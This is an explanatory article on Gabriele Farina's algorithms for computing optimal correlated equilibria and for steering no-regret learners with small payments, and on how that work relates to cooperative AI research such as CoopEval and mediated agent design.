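# Gabriele Farina's equilibrium computation research and cooperative AI

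## Farina's research, the cooperative AI agenda and the people who link them

Equilibrium computation is the study of algorithms that find stable outcomes when several parties with different goals interact. An outcome is stable if no party has a reason to change its behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. Gabriele Farina, an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designs such algorithms, mainly for situations where the parties take turns and hide information from one another, as in poker or an auction. Cooperative AI is a younger field that studies how AI systems can reach outcomes that are good for everyone involved, whether they interact with each other or with people, even though their goals differ. The two fields overlap because stable outcomes are often bad, and part of Farina's research is about finding better outcomes that are still stable.

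Farina studied control engineering at Politecnico di Milano, then completed a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University (2016 to 2023) under Tuomas Sandholm. He spent a year as a research scientist at Meta's AI laboratory from August 2022, overlapping with the end of his doctorate (Farina, 2023, *Curriculum Vitae*). There he worked on Cicero, a program that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy. He joined MIT in September 2023. In 2024 he became an Early Career Fellow of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences lists his fellowship under "Assurance", one of the "hard problems" it uses to group its fellows (Schmidt Sciences, *Gabriele Farina*).

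Farina describes the purpose of his work largely in terms of computation. In a May 2026 MIT News profile, *Games people — and machines — play*, he explains that his group looks for efficient ways to find stable points in situations so large that a direct calculation could take a billion years. He aims to better predict and control systems of interacting agents, and to "compute good solutions to large multi-agent interactions", but he does not say for whom the solutions should be good. His AI2050 project starts instead from a problem with optimal strategies themselves. In games with hidden information, these strategies are often randomised, hard to interpret and hard to verify, so people can misapply them and opponents can exploit them. The project aims to balance interpretability against strategic soundness, with auction design and security games as test cases. This is the closest he comes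 to a safety concern, but it is about whether anyone can trust a computed strategy rather than whether the agents cooperate.

Farina does not mention cooperative AI or AI safety by name in any of these texts or on his personal web page, and if he has made a public statement about either elsewhere, it is hard to find. The argument that his research serves cooperative AI therefore comes from other people or is left to the reader.

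Farina's web page divides his research into six lines. He says he includes one of them, "Correlation and Mediated Equilibria", because most of the literature computes strategies for individuals who maximise their own payoff, while many real interactions call for strategies that several parties coordinate. He lists sixteen papers there and forty under learning dynamics, with some papers under both. Much of the rest of his work is about winning games. For example, the 2025 program for Stratego, a war game with hidden pieces, beat the best human player of all time with 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

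### Games, equilibria and a mediator

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The game of Chicken shows why such an equilibrium can be disappointing. Two drivers, Row and Column, head towards each other, and each may dare (drive on) or yield (swerve). The table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

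| | Column dares | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Row yields** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both players yielding gives the highest total, 12, but it is not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to daring and get 7 instead of 6. The game has two pure Nash equilibria, meaning equilibria without randomisation. In each, one player dares and the other yields, for a total of 9. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player dares with some probability p. A player will randomise only if both actions give the same expected payoff. Daring gives 7(1 − p), because it gives 7 when the other player yields and nothing otherwise. Yielding gives 2p + 6(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/3, where each player expects 4.67, for a total of 9.33, and the players crash one time in nine.

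In 1974, Robert Aumann proposed a way to do better. A mediator outside the game draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player what to do. Suppose the draw is (Yield, Yield) half the time and each of the lopsided outcomes a quarter of the time. The expected total is then ½ × 12 + ½ × 9 = 10.5, or 5.25 each.

The players are free to ignore the advice, but neither gains by doing so if the other follows it. If the mediator tells Row to dare, Row can infer that Column was told to yield, because the mediator never tells both to dare. Daring gives Row 7 and yielding would give 6, so Row obeys. If the mediator tells Row to yield, which happens three times in four, Column will also yield in two-thirds of those cases and dare in the other third. Row's expected payoff is then ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4.67 from yielding and ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 0 = 4.67 from daring, so Row has no reason to disobey. By symmetry,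 the same is true for Column. A rule for private recommendations that neither player can gain by disobeying is called a correlated equilibrium.

Because of the tie at 4.67, the mediator can't recommend mutual yielding any more often. If it did, a player told to yield would be more confident that the other would yield too, and would do better to dare. The highest total payoff of any correlated equilibrium in this game is therefore 10.5, so this equilibrium is optimal if the objective is the sum of payoffs. A mediator who can only advise cannot obtain the remaining 1.5 points. The recommendations must also be private. If the mediator announced the whole draw, each player would know when the other was going to yield, and would dare. A public draw can only randomize among Nash equilibria, and in Chicken the average total from doing so is never more than 9.33.

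In general form, let μ(a, s) be the probability that the mediator recommends action a to player i and the combination s to everybody else, and let u be player i's payoff. Obedience requires, for every recommended action a and every alternative b, that

Σₛ μ(a, s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0.

These conditions are linear in μ, so for a game small enough to write out as a table, a computer can find the best correlated equilibrium by linear programming, a standard and fast method. Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, which makes the conditions nonlinear and the problem much harder in general.

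### Learning, and games that unfold over time

Players can reach an equilibrium by learning, without anyone having to compute it. Their learning is usually measured by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single fixed strategy throughout, had the other players' moves stayed the same. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero as play goes on.

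Suppose that a hundred rounds of Chicken match the mediator's proportions, with fifty rounds of mutual yielding and twenty-five of each lopsided outcome. Row earns 50 × 6 + 25 × 7 + 25 × 2 = 525. Daring in every round would also have earned Row 525, from 7 in each of the seventy-five rounds in which Column yielded, and always yielding would have earned only 500, so Row's regret is zero. Internal regret, a finer measure, compares what a player earned with what they would have earned by replacing one action with another every time they played it. Row earned 350 in the seventy-five rounds in which Row yielded, and would have earned the same by daring in those rounds. The requirement that no such swap would have earned more is the obedience condition again, with past frequencies in place of the mediator's probabilities.

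Celli, Marchesi and colleagues note in *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* that theorists have known for more than twenty years that if all players keep their internal regret small in a repeated game, the frequencies of their play converge to a correlated equilibrium. Keeping ordinary regret small guarantees only a weaker version, in which players must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the advice. The result is attractive for AI because players need no central planner and can each learn from their own payoffs without knowing anyone else's. But it doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium they reach. In Chicken, they may settle on either of the two lopsided Nash equilibria, which are also correlated equilibria and each have a total payoff of 9.

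Most interactions of interest do not fit in a table. An extensive-form game, such as poker, is drawn as a tree of successive moves, and players may not see everything that has happened. A strategy in such a game must name an action for every situation the player can tell apart, so ten two-way decisions make 1,024 strategies, and real games have far more. If the mediator gave a player the full plan at the start, the player would learn a lot about what the others will do and could use that to deviate. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator therefore reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches that decision.

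Farina, Andrea Celli, Alberto Marchesi and Nicola Gatti extended the learning result to these games. Their paper won a best paper award in 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. At the same conference, Farina and Sandholm presented an efficient algorithm for finding the optimal correlated equilibrium of a two-player tree game, provided that both players can see all chance events, such as dice rolls. That condition limits the result to a narrow class of games, and the two lines of work that bear most directly on cooperation address how to select a good equilibrium in wider classes. One turns the search for the best equilibrium into a two-player zero-sum game, and the other uses small payments to move learning players towards it.

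### What cooperative AI researchers ask for

NeurIPS's *CoopAI2020* (2020), an early workshop in the field, described problems of cooperation as those in which "agents seek ways to jointly improve their welfare". Its examples ranged from highway driving to disarmament and climate change. The organisers invited papers on topics including multi-agent learning, commitment problems, trust and reputation, mechanism design and negotiating agents (NeurIPS, *Cooperative AI*). Research on equilibria with mediators could fit within these topics.

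Three documents set out the agenda at greater length. Allan Dafoe and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in 2020, and Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld wrote *Foundations of Cooperative AI* in 2023. The longest, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), is a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation that builds on both. It takes from *Open Problems* the argument that AI agents can serve their own users faithfully and still end up in conflict if the users' interests diverge, and the hope that AI systems might help as mediators. It draws on *Foundations* for how artificial agents differ from human ones: they may be able to make credible commitments and inspect one another, and they can easily share information and copy themselves.

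Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where society wants competition, such as between sellers in a market. They also list seven risk factors that can cause these failures, including private information, destabilising feedback between adaptive systems, and difficulty making believable commitments. As an example of a social dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if everyone cooperated, they cite a 2024 benchmark in which language models shared fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the best models at the time sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.

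Their broad definition of conflict covers any outcome, among agents with partly opposed interests, that some other outcome could improve on for one agent without hurting another. In Chicken, the mediator's scheme counts as conflict because 6 each would beat 5.25 each, but the lopsided outcomes do not, because no other outcome raises one player's 2 without cutting the other's 7. Yet the scheme has the higher total, and most people would probably call it fairer. Someone has to decide what to optimise before an algorithm can find an optimal equilibrium, and equilibrium theory does not settle that choice. Hammond and colleagues warn in a footnote that even the idea of one "right" equilibrium is contentious, as is the idea that agents choose among equilibria at all.

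Several of the remedies they discuss are close to Farina's subjects. Agents that have had little or no chance to learn from past dealings with one another need another way to coordinate, such as communication or a correlation device (in effect, Aumann's mediator). When agents have selfish reasons not to cooperate, a designer can learn to pay them for cooperating, an approach called adaptive mechanism design. According to the report, by early 2025 such methods had worked only for fairly simple learning agents in fairly simple environments, and nobody had yet really transferred them to agents built on language models. The report also considers a remedy unlikely to help if it requires every agent to run the same learning algorithm or someone to rewrite the agents' objectives, because private, self-interested developers will build their agents independently. No-regret learning is comparatively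 promising under these conditions, since many different algorithms have the no-regret property and a selfish developer has reason to want it.

The report's bibliography lists hundreds of works, but none of Farina's papers on correlated equilibria and mediators. The only paper it lists with Farina as a co-author is the Cicero paper, which Hammond and colleagues cite twice in passing, once as an example of research on pure competition and once for the possibility that groups of AI agents might compete against other groups. Calling it pure competition is debatable, because the game Cicero plays consists largely of making alliances. The bibliography does include other work on correlated equilibria and mediators, such as Aumann's original papers, the 2000 paper by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell on how simple learning leads to correlated equilibrium, and another team's work on mediators in reinforcement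 learning.

### Shared people, venues and money

The personal ties are closer than the citations suggest. The main link is Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who sat on Farina's thesis committee. He, Farina and Sandholm wrote both 2023 papers on mediators with seven others: *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* and *Steering No-Regret Learners to Optimal Equilibria* (Farina's title for it at the time). Conitzer and Farina published together again in 2025. Conitzer was also an adviser on the Hammond report, so at least one of its 44 authors knew the mediator papers well. The report does cite another co-author of those papers, Andreas Haupt, for work on using formal contracts to resolve social dilemmas. The gap probably exists because the report's authors had a great deal of ground to cover and did not think of equilibrium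 computation as central to it.

Farina also co-authored three papers at the Cooperative AI workshop in December 2020, where Thore Graepel and Dafoe presented the open problems agenda, according to the programme in NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020). Two were the results on correlated equilibrium described above. The third dealt with "collusive" strategies, which a team agrees on before play begins and then uses against an opponent. Much the same mathematics therefore applies to the coordination that cooperative AI researchers want and to the collusion they fear. The submissions are weak evidence of commitment to the field, since Farina and his co-authors took all three papers to a workshop on reinforcement learning in games a few weeks later.

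The Cooperative AI Foundation granted Conitzer 500,000 US dollars for 2021 to 2025 to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon, which he directs. The lab aims to develop the decision theory and game theory that advanced machine agents would need to cooperate, and to understand how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. Conitzer worked on the mediator papers during the grant period, but the grant is for his lab, not Farina. Farina does not appear in any of the twelve entries on the foundation's list of grants, last updated in December 2024. The only award to MIT on the list went to Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for a contest in which learning agents had to cooperate with partners they had never met.

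## Mediators and mechanisms computed by learning

Learning can leave players in a poor correlated equilibrium. Linear programming finds the best one in a small game like Chicken, but in games with many successive moves the calculation can become far too large. Farina and his co-authors found a way to compute the best equilibrium with learning algorithms.

### Why the best equilibrium is hard to find

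Computer scientists count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. By this standard, correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria. Polynomial-time algorithms can find one correlated equilibrium, even in tree games with many players. Nobody has such an algorithm for Nash equilibria in general, and there is strong evidence that none exists.

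Farina, Conitzer and others extended this advantage beyond games. Solving a variational inequality means finding a point from which a given force does not push towards any other permitted point. Nash equilibrium is an example, with the players' incentives as the force. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) relaxes the problem by allowing a random draw of points that meets the condition only on average. The relaxed problem can be solved in polynomial time, according to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025), and may also have better solutions, just as correlated equilibria can have higher total payoffs than Nash equilibria.

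The advantage disappears when the goal is the best correlated equilibrium. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier results showing that finding one is NP-hard in tree games. No polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. In general, even finding an equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one is intractable.

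Tree games are difficult because the mediator has to act as if it had forgotten some of what it knows. Suppose Row has seen a card that Column has not. The mediator can use the card when advising Row but not when advising Column, because that would reveal the card. It must therefore advise Column as if it had forgotten what it knew while advising Row. All the advice still has to fit together, and planning with such gaps in memory is itself a hard problem.

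Working without Farina, Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm (2022) removed the difficulty in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* by giving the mediator a memory. Players report what they have seen, and the mediator remembers every report and can use it to advise any player. The best equilibrium then takes only polynomial time to compute, but the players must trust one party with all their private information. In a communication equilibrium, players can lie to the mediator, so the rules must make honesty worthwhile. In a certification equilibrium, they can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

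Farina had already worked on the version without reports. In 2019, he, Chun Kai Ling, Fei Fang and Sandholm expressed optimal correlation as a saddle-point problem, in which one side tries to raise a quantity that the other tries to lower. They also supplied two test games, Battleship and Sheriff. The method in the 2023 paper is guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium, unlike the learning method he developed with Celli and colleagues in 2020.

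### A contest between a mediator and a deviator

Zhang and colleagues start from the revelation principle, a standard result. In the settings they study, any equilibrium has an equivalent one in which all players report honestly and follow the mediator's advice. They can therefore limit the search to rules for the mediator under which no player gains by lying or disobeying.

The next step replaces this strict requirement with a fine. The mediator's score is

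(the mediator's objective) − λ × (the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone),

where λ is a number that sets the size of the fine. An imaginary opponent, the deviator, chooses the deviations that hurt the score most. Whatever the mediator gains the deviator loses, so this is a two-player zero-sum game, however many players the original game had.

The game starts with a fair coin flip that determines whether there is a deviator. If there is, the deviator controls one randomly chosen player, and the others obey the mediator. The mediator never learns whether there is a deviator, so it cannot behave well only when there is one. The payoffs are scaled so that the mediator's average payoff equals the score above.

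Chicken shows why the size of λ matters. If the mediator always recommends mutual yielding, the total payoff is 12, but each player could gain 1 by daring. With λ = 0.5, this scheme scores 12 − 0.5 × 2 = 11. The best scheme that gives players no reason to deviate scores only 10.5, so the mediator chooses advice that real players would ignore. With λ = 1, always recommending mutual yielding scores 10, so the scheme that players would follow scores higher. The two tie at λ = 0.75, and for any higher value the mediator chooses the true optimum of 10.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that every game they consider has such a threshold.

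The conversion is useful because two-player zero-sum games are the best understood class of games, and learning algorithms for them produced the programs that beat professional poker players. If the mediator and the deviator both use no-regret algorithms, and λ grows suitably with the number of rounds T, the mediator's average strategy converges to the set of optimal equilibria. With standard algorithms, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. With "optimistic" algorithms, which try to anticipate the next round, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many. These were the first learning dynamics proven to converge to optimal equilibria.

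This learning happens in simulation, before anyone plays the real game, so the designer needs a complete model of the game, including every player's payoffs. The conversion does not remove NP-hardness. For correlated equilibria, the set of strategies the mediator must search can still be exponentially large.

A large λ can also make the mediator's objective hard to learn. The threshold is usually unknown and can be very high. Halving the players' payoffs without changing the mediator's objective doubles the threshold. The rewards in the contest grow with λ, so if λ is 1,000, they run into the thousands, while the differences in the objective may be a single point. An algorithm that stores a separate number for each decision can be precise enough to detect those differences. But deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, estimates values only roughly, and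 even a small relative error can be larger than the differences in the objective.

Zhang and colleagues' second version avoids this by setting the mediator a target. The deviator chooses between two kinds of complaint: that the objective falls short of the target, or that a particular player would gain by disobeying. If the mediator has a strategy that makes every complaint false, the target is achievable and the algorithm raises it; otherwise the algorithm lowers it. In Chicken, a search between 0 and 12 would find that 6, 9 and 10.5 are achievable but 11.25 and 10.875 are not, closing in on 10.5. If the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the rewards in this contest always lie between −2 and 2. The drawback is that the algorithm must solve several games instead of one.

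### Tests on games and auctions

Zhang and colleagues compared the first version with Zhang and Sandholm's linear programming method on 23 game instances and seven kinds of equilibrium. Each run had an hour to get within 1% of the game's payoff range. The table shows results on three of the instances for extensive-form correlated equilibrium and communication equilibrium.

| Game (positions in the tree) | Correlated, linear programming | Correlated, learning | Communication, linear programming | Communication, learning |
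|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship (23,839) | 9 s | 1.6 s | over 1 h | 4 min 41 s |
| Bridge endgame (910,737) | over 1 h | 13.5 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| Ridesharing (6,238) | over 1 h | over 1 h | 8 min 54 s | 4 s |

Learning was often more than ten times faster than linear programming. The ridesharing game, in which two drivers compete for passengers, shows how much the mediator's memory affects computation time. Although the game is small, neither method found the best correlated equilibrium in an hour, while learning found the best communication equilibrium in four seconds. The comparison somewhat favors learning, because its times are the best from several settings of the algorithm. At ten times the precision, linear programming was faster in some cases. In one Sheriff game, it found the communication equilibrium in under two minutes, while learning took ten.

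The same method can design a mechanism, a set of rules that determines outcomes and payments from what participants report, as an auction does. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice when the others are honest. In the test, two bidders, each with a budget of 1, competed for one item in each of two rounds, and valued each item at 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is optimal when there is a single item. It is not optimal in this two-round setting, because a bidder must also consider both budgets in the next round.

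The computed auction was incentive-compatible, up to a small numerical error, and raised more revenue than any of the second-price auctions in the comparison. A first-price auction would have raised even more if everyone bid honestly, but real bidders would bid less than the items were worth to them. The computed auction gave an item away for free about 8% of the time. This can encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier and so compete harder. Economists designing auctions by hand had recently found the same technique.

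A four-round auction was too big for the exact method, so the team used deep reinforcement learning with the target-setting version. This approach reached revenue of about 1.1, while no second-price auction exceeded 1. These figures are less certain, because the neural networks that search for profitable lies may miss some. Deep learning failed on the version with a fixed λ, as the team had expected.

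The objective in these auctions was the seller's revenue, but the algorithm would work equally well if the objective were the bidders' welfare, or one player's payoff at everyone else's expense.

### When advice is not enough

Even a mediator with a good objective may be unable to bring about cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so neither will follow advice to cooperate, and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of a single round. An algorithm that finds the optimal correlated equilibrium would correctly return mutual defection, with a total payoff of 2, although mutual cooperation would give 4.

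A mediator that can act for the players does better than one that only advises them. Suppose it promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate their moves to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 otherwise. If the partner does not delegate, delegating is no worse than defecting. The mediator does better because it can change one player's move when the other refuses to delegate.

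A binding contract also works. If it makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator gives 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, so cooperating is better. Repetition works too if the players are likely to meet again. If each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, and each player plans to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, cooperating throughout earns an expected 10 points, compared with 7 for defecting at once.

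Zhang and Sandholm's framework also allows mediators with more power than an adviser. Zhang and colleagues say that 2023 work by Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev on mediators in reinforcement learning computes one of the framework's equilibrium concepts, using a similar method but without theoretical guarantees. The Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore an obstacle to mediators that can only advise, not to computing mediators by learning.

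### CoopEval: mechanisms for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether such changes get language models to cooperate. Emanuel Tewolde is a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, and Conitzer, whose lab FOCAL took part, was one of the two senior authors. They compared four mechanisms, using the word more loosely than auction designers do:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
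- **Reputation:** players change partners each round and see the new partner's record. A fuller version also includes the records of the partner's past partners.
- **Mediation:** players can delegate their move to a mediator whose plan is public.
- **Contracts:** players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players chose one by approval voting.

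The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers name a price from $2 to $5, and each does better by slightly undercutting the other. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. In the Public Goods game, three players can pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally, so players get back only half of their own contribution.

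Six models, all released by the end of 2025, took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that players get 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

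| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the Public Goods game, and selection eliminated it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation.

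The differences between mechanisms are striking because the researchers proved that all four can sustain full cooperation if future rounds are likely enough. But they proved only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the models still had to find the better one. Some failed for simple reasons. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Under the reputation mechanisms, the models expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations.

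Payoffs can also be uneven in ways an average doesn't show. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation did well because they are easy to understand. A contract states the new incentives, and with a mediator a player only decides whether to delegate, but a reputation has to be interpreted. He cautions that the study compared particular implementations, and that reputation might have done better if the models had first agreed on a norm for judging one another. He also warns that agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders. He proposes "mechanism cards", based on the documents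 that AI companies publish about their models, to record each mechanism's requirements, guarantees, test results and safety failures.

Tewolde and colleagues think that finding a good mediator or contract is perhaps the critical task in these mechanisms, and they left it to the language models. One well-designed proposal was often enough, but the weaker models' proposals often failed in the harder games. An algorithm like Zhang and colleagues' could in principle compute the mediator instead, if the designer knew the payoffs. CoopEval does not explore this option, and it cites only one of Farina's papers, the one on Cicero.

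### Mediating the choice of agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that mediation should begin earlier, when companies and users choose which agents to deploy. The best choice of model, prompt or tools depends on what others choose, so the choice is a game that can have a bad equilibrium. In one of their examples, two parties to a negotiation both pick cheap models, and one adds a pricing tool that strengthens its bargaining position. Each ends up with 3.90, whereas they would have got 3.91 and 4.23 with better models and no tool.

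They discuss four remedies, any of which a platform hosting the agents could apply: restricting the parties' choices, paying for good ones, recommending choices through a correlation device, and controlling what information the parties receive. They acknowledge that intervention can stifle innovation or shift benefits from one party to another, and they want research on when mediation is justified.

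A later version, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, adds a case study based on records of language models bargaining. Two users each choose one of 13 models. Limiting both to Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated model, raised the total payoff in equilibrium by about 11%. Leaving the outdated model in created another equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. Private recommendations backed by vouchers raised the total by about 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original total. The payoffs are averages from past games, and nobody tested whether real users would follow the recommendations.

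Madmon and Tennenholtz found the best recommendations and vouchers with linear programming, which is enough for a 13-by-13 table. They want future work to model the choice of agents together with the interaction that follows, which would usually mean a game with successive moves and hidden information. Zhang and colleagues built their method for such games, but the later version of Madmon and Tennenholtz's paper cites CoopEval and none of Farina's papers.

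## Steering learning agents with small payments

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies how a mediator could use payments to move players away from a bad equilibrium they have already learned, since computing a good one in simulation does not help them. The same team wrote the 2023 paper on computing optimal equilibria and first presented the steering work in 2024.

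In their model, the players repeat the same game for T rounds. The mediator knows the game, including everyone's payoffs, and has a target equilibrium. It watches each round and can pay players, but it cannot fine them. It does not know how they learn, but it knows an upper limit on their regret, R(T), which must grow more slowly than T. The steering problem is to bring the players to the target while the average payment per round shrinks to zero. With unlimited money the task would be trivial, because the mediator could pay the players to do anything.

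### Insuring players against each other

In a Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between Stag and Hare. If both choose Stag, each gets 1. A hunter who chooses Stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who chooses Hare gets 0.5 whatever the other does. Both choosing Stag and both choosing Hare are equilibria. A hunter expects to do better with Stag only if they expect the other to choose it more than half the time, so learners who start with lower expectations drift towards Hare and stay there. They have no regret, since always choosing Stag would have earned them nothing.

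Now suppose the mediator pays a hunter a small bonus, α, for choosing Stag, plus 1 if the other hunter chooses Hare.

| A hunter's total | Other chooses Stag | Other chooses Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, without payments | 1 | 0 |
| Stag, with payments | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| Hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Stag is now strictly dominant, meaning it is better than Hare whatever the other hunter does. The extra 1 insures a hunter who chooses Stag against the other choosing Hare. Once both choose Stag, the mediator no longer owes the extra 1 and pays only α. Zhang and colleagues took the insurance idea from a 2004 paper by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. Tennenholtz later proposed mediating the choice of agents.

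In this game, the insurance alone would be enough. The bonus matters when players are indifferent at the target equilibrium, like the driver in Chicken who expects 4.67 from either yielding or daring. A no-regret learner could choose either action, and α breaks the tie.

For games that fit in a table, the team sets α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T and n is the number of players. They prove that the average payment to each player and the distance from the target are then both at most 2√ε. With two hunters, a regret limit of √T and a million rounds, ε is 0.008, α is about 0.09 and the bound is about 0.18. The distance adds up the errors in how often each outcome occurs, so it is twice the share of rounds that miss the target, and the hunters miss it in at most 9% of rounds. Over 100 million rounds, the bound falls to about 0.06, or 3% of rounds.

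The bound has to cover games in which the target is better than the alternatives by only α. In this game, though, a hunter gives up 0.59 each time he chooses Hare, and a learner with so little regret can do so only rarely. The hunters would miss the target in fewer than 1% of the first million rounds.

Total spending still grows. The bonus alone comes to about 89,000 points per hunter over a million rounds and 2.8 million points over 100 million rounds.

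### What small payments cannot do

Small payments work only if the target is already an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so to sustain mutual cooperation the mediator would have to pay each player at least 1 in every round. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) prove a similar limit for a two-player investment game in which only the mediator knows whether conditions are good. For some targets, even combining public signals with shrinking payments is not enough, and the researchers calculate a minimum payment per round.

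A fixed total budget, however large, is not enough either. No-regret learners may have some regret, and the total allowed grows with the number of rounds T until it exceeds any fixed budget. Zhang and colleagues describe players who return to the bad equilibrium whenever they can. Each time the mediator offers enough to break that equilibrium, the players collect at least half a point between them. A budget of B therefore runs out after at most 2B such rounds, and the players then stay at the bad equilibrium permanently.

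Payments alone also cannot keep players at a mixed equilibrium. Suppose two players get 1 each if their actions match and −1 each if they differ, and the mediator wants them both to randomise evenly. Any payment that favours one action pushes them towards it, and without payments they can settle on a matching pair. The mediator also needs to give advice, so that it can do the randomising itself and reward the players for the single fixed strategy of following its recommendations. With advice, the team's methods can steer players to any correlated equilibrium, including the 10.5-point scheme in Chicken.

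Games with successive moves raise a further problem, because the mediator may see only what happened, not what players would have done in situations that never arose. If it could see complete strategies, perhaps by inspecting the agents' code, it could pay each player as if everyone else had followed the target, and payments with a constant cap would work.

The team uses an n-player Stag Hunt to show why such a cap fails otherwise. Chance picks one of n + 1 cases with equal probability. In n of them, only one player chooses, getting 0.5 for Hare and nothing for Stag. In the remaining case, the players choose in turn, starting with a random player. Each player gets 1 if all choose Stag, but if anyone chooses Hare, the game ends and everyone gets nothing. No player knows which case they are in.

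Suppose everyone chooses Hare. If the mediator pays lone players for choosing Stag, it must keep paying after everyone has switched to Stag, because a lone player's round looks the same either way. The only useful payment that would stop is one to a player who opens the group case with Stag and is followed by a player who chooses Hare. But each player opens the group case only 1/n as often as they choose alone, so this payment would have to exceed n/2 to outweigh the 0.5 from Hare. With enough players, n/2 exceeds any cap on payments.

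The team solves this by letting the cap rise with T. If everyone follows the target, each player gets α. If anyone deviates, each player who followed it gets a large sum, P. The table gives the rates for learners whose regret grows as √T.

| Setting | Average payment | Distance from target | Largest single payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game in a table | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | constant |
| Tree game, mediator sees full strategies | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | constant |
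| Tree game, mediator sees only actual play | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | grows as T^(1/8) |
| Mediator sees full strategies and computes the target during play | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | constant |

In the last setting, the mediator starts with an objective instead of a target. It uses the zero-sum contest from the 2023 paper, with the real players as the deviator, and its advice improves as the players learn.

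At a rate of T^(−1/8), halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds. The constants are large too. In a tree game with 100 possible endings and payoffs between 0 and 1, the theorem for actual play applies only after about 6.6 trillion rounds. Even then it guarantees only that the average payment is at most 2, which is more than the players could earn from the game itself. The team did not try to optimise these constants, so the theorem is better evidence that steering is possible than of how much it would cost.

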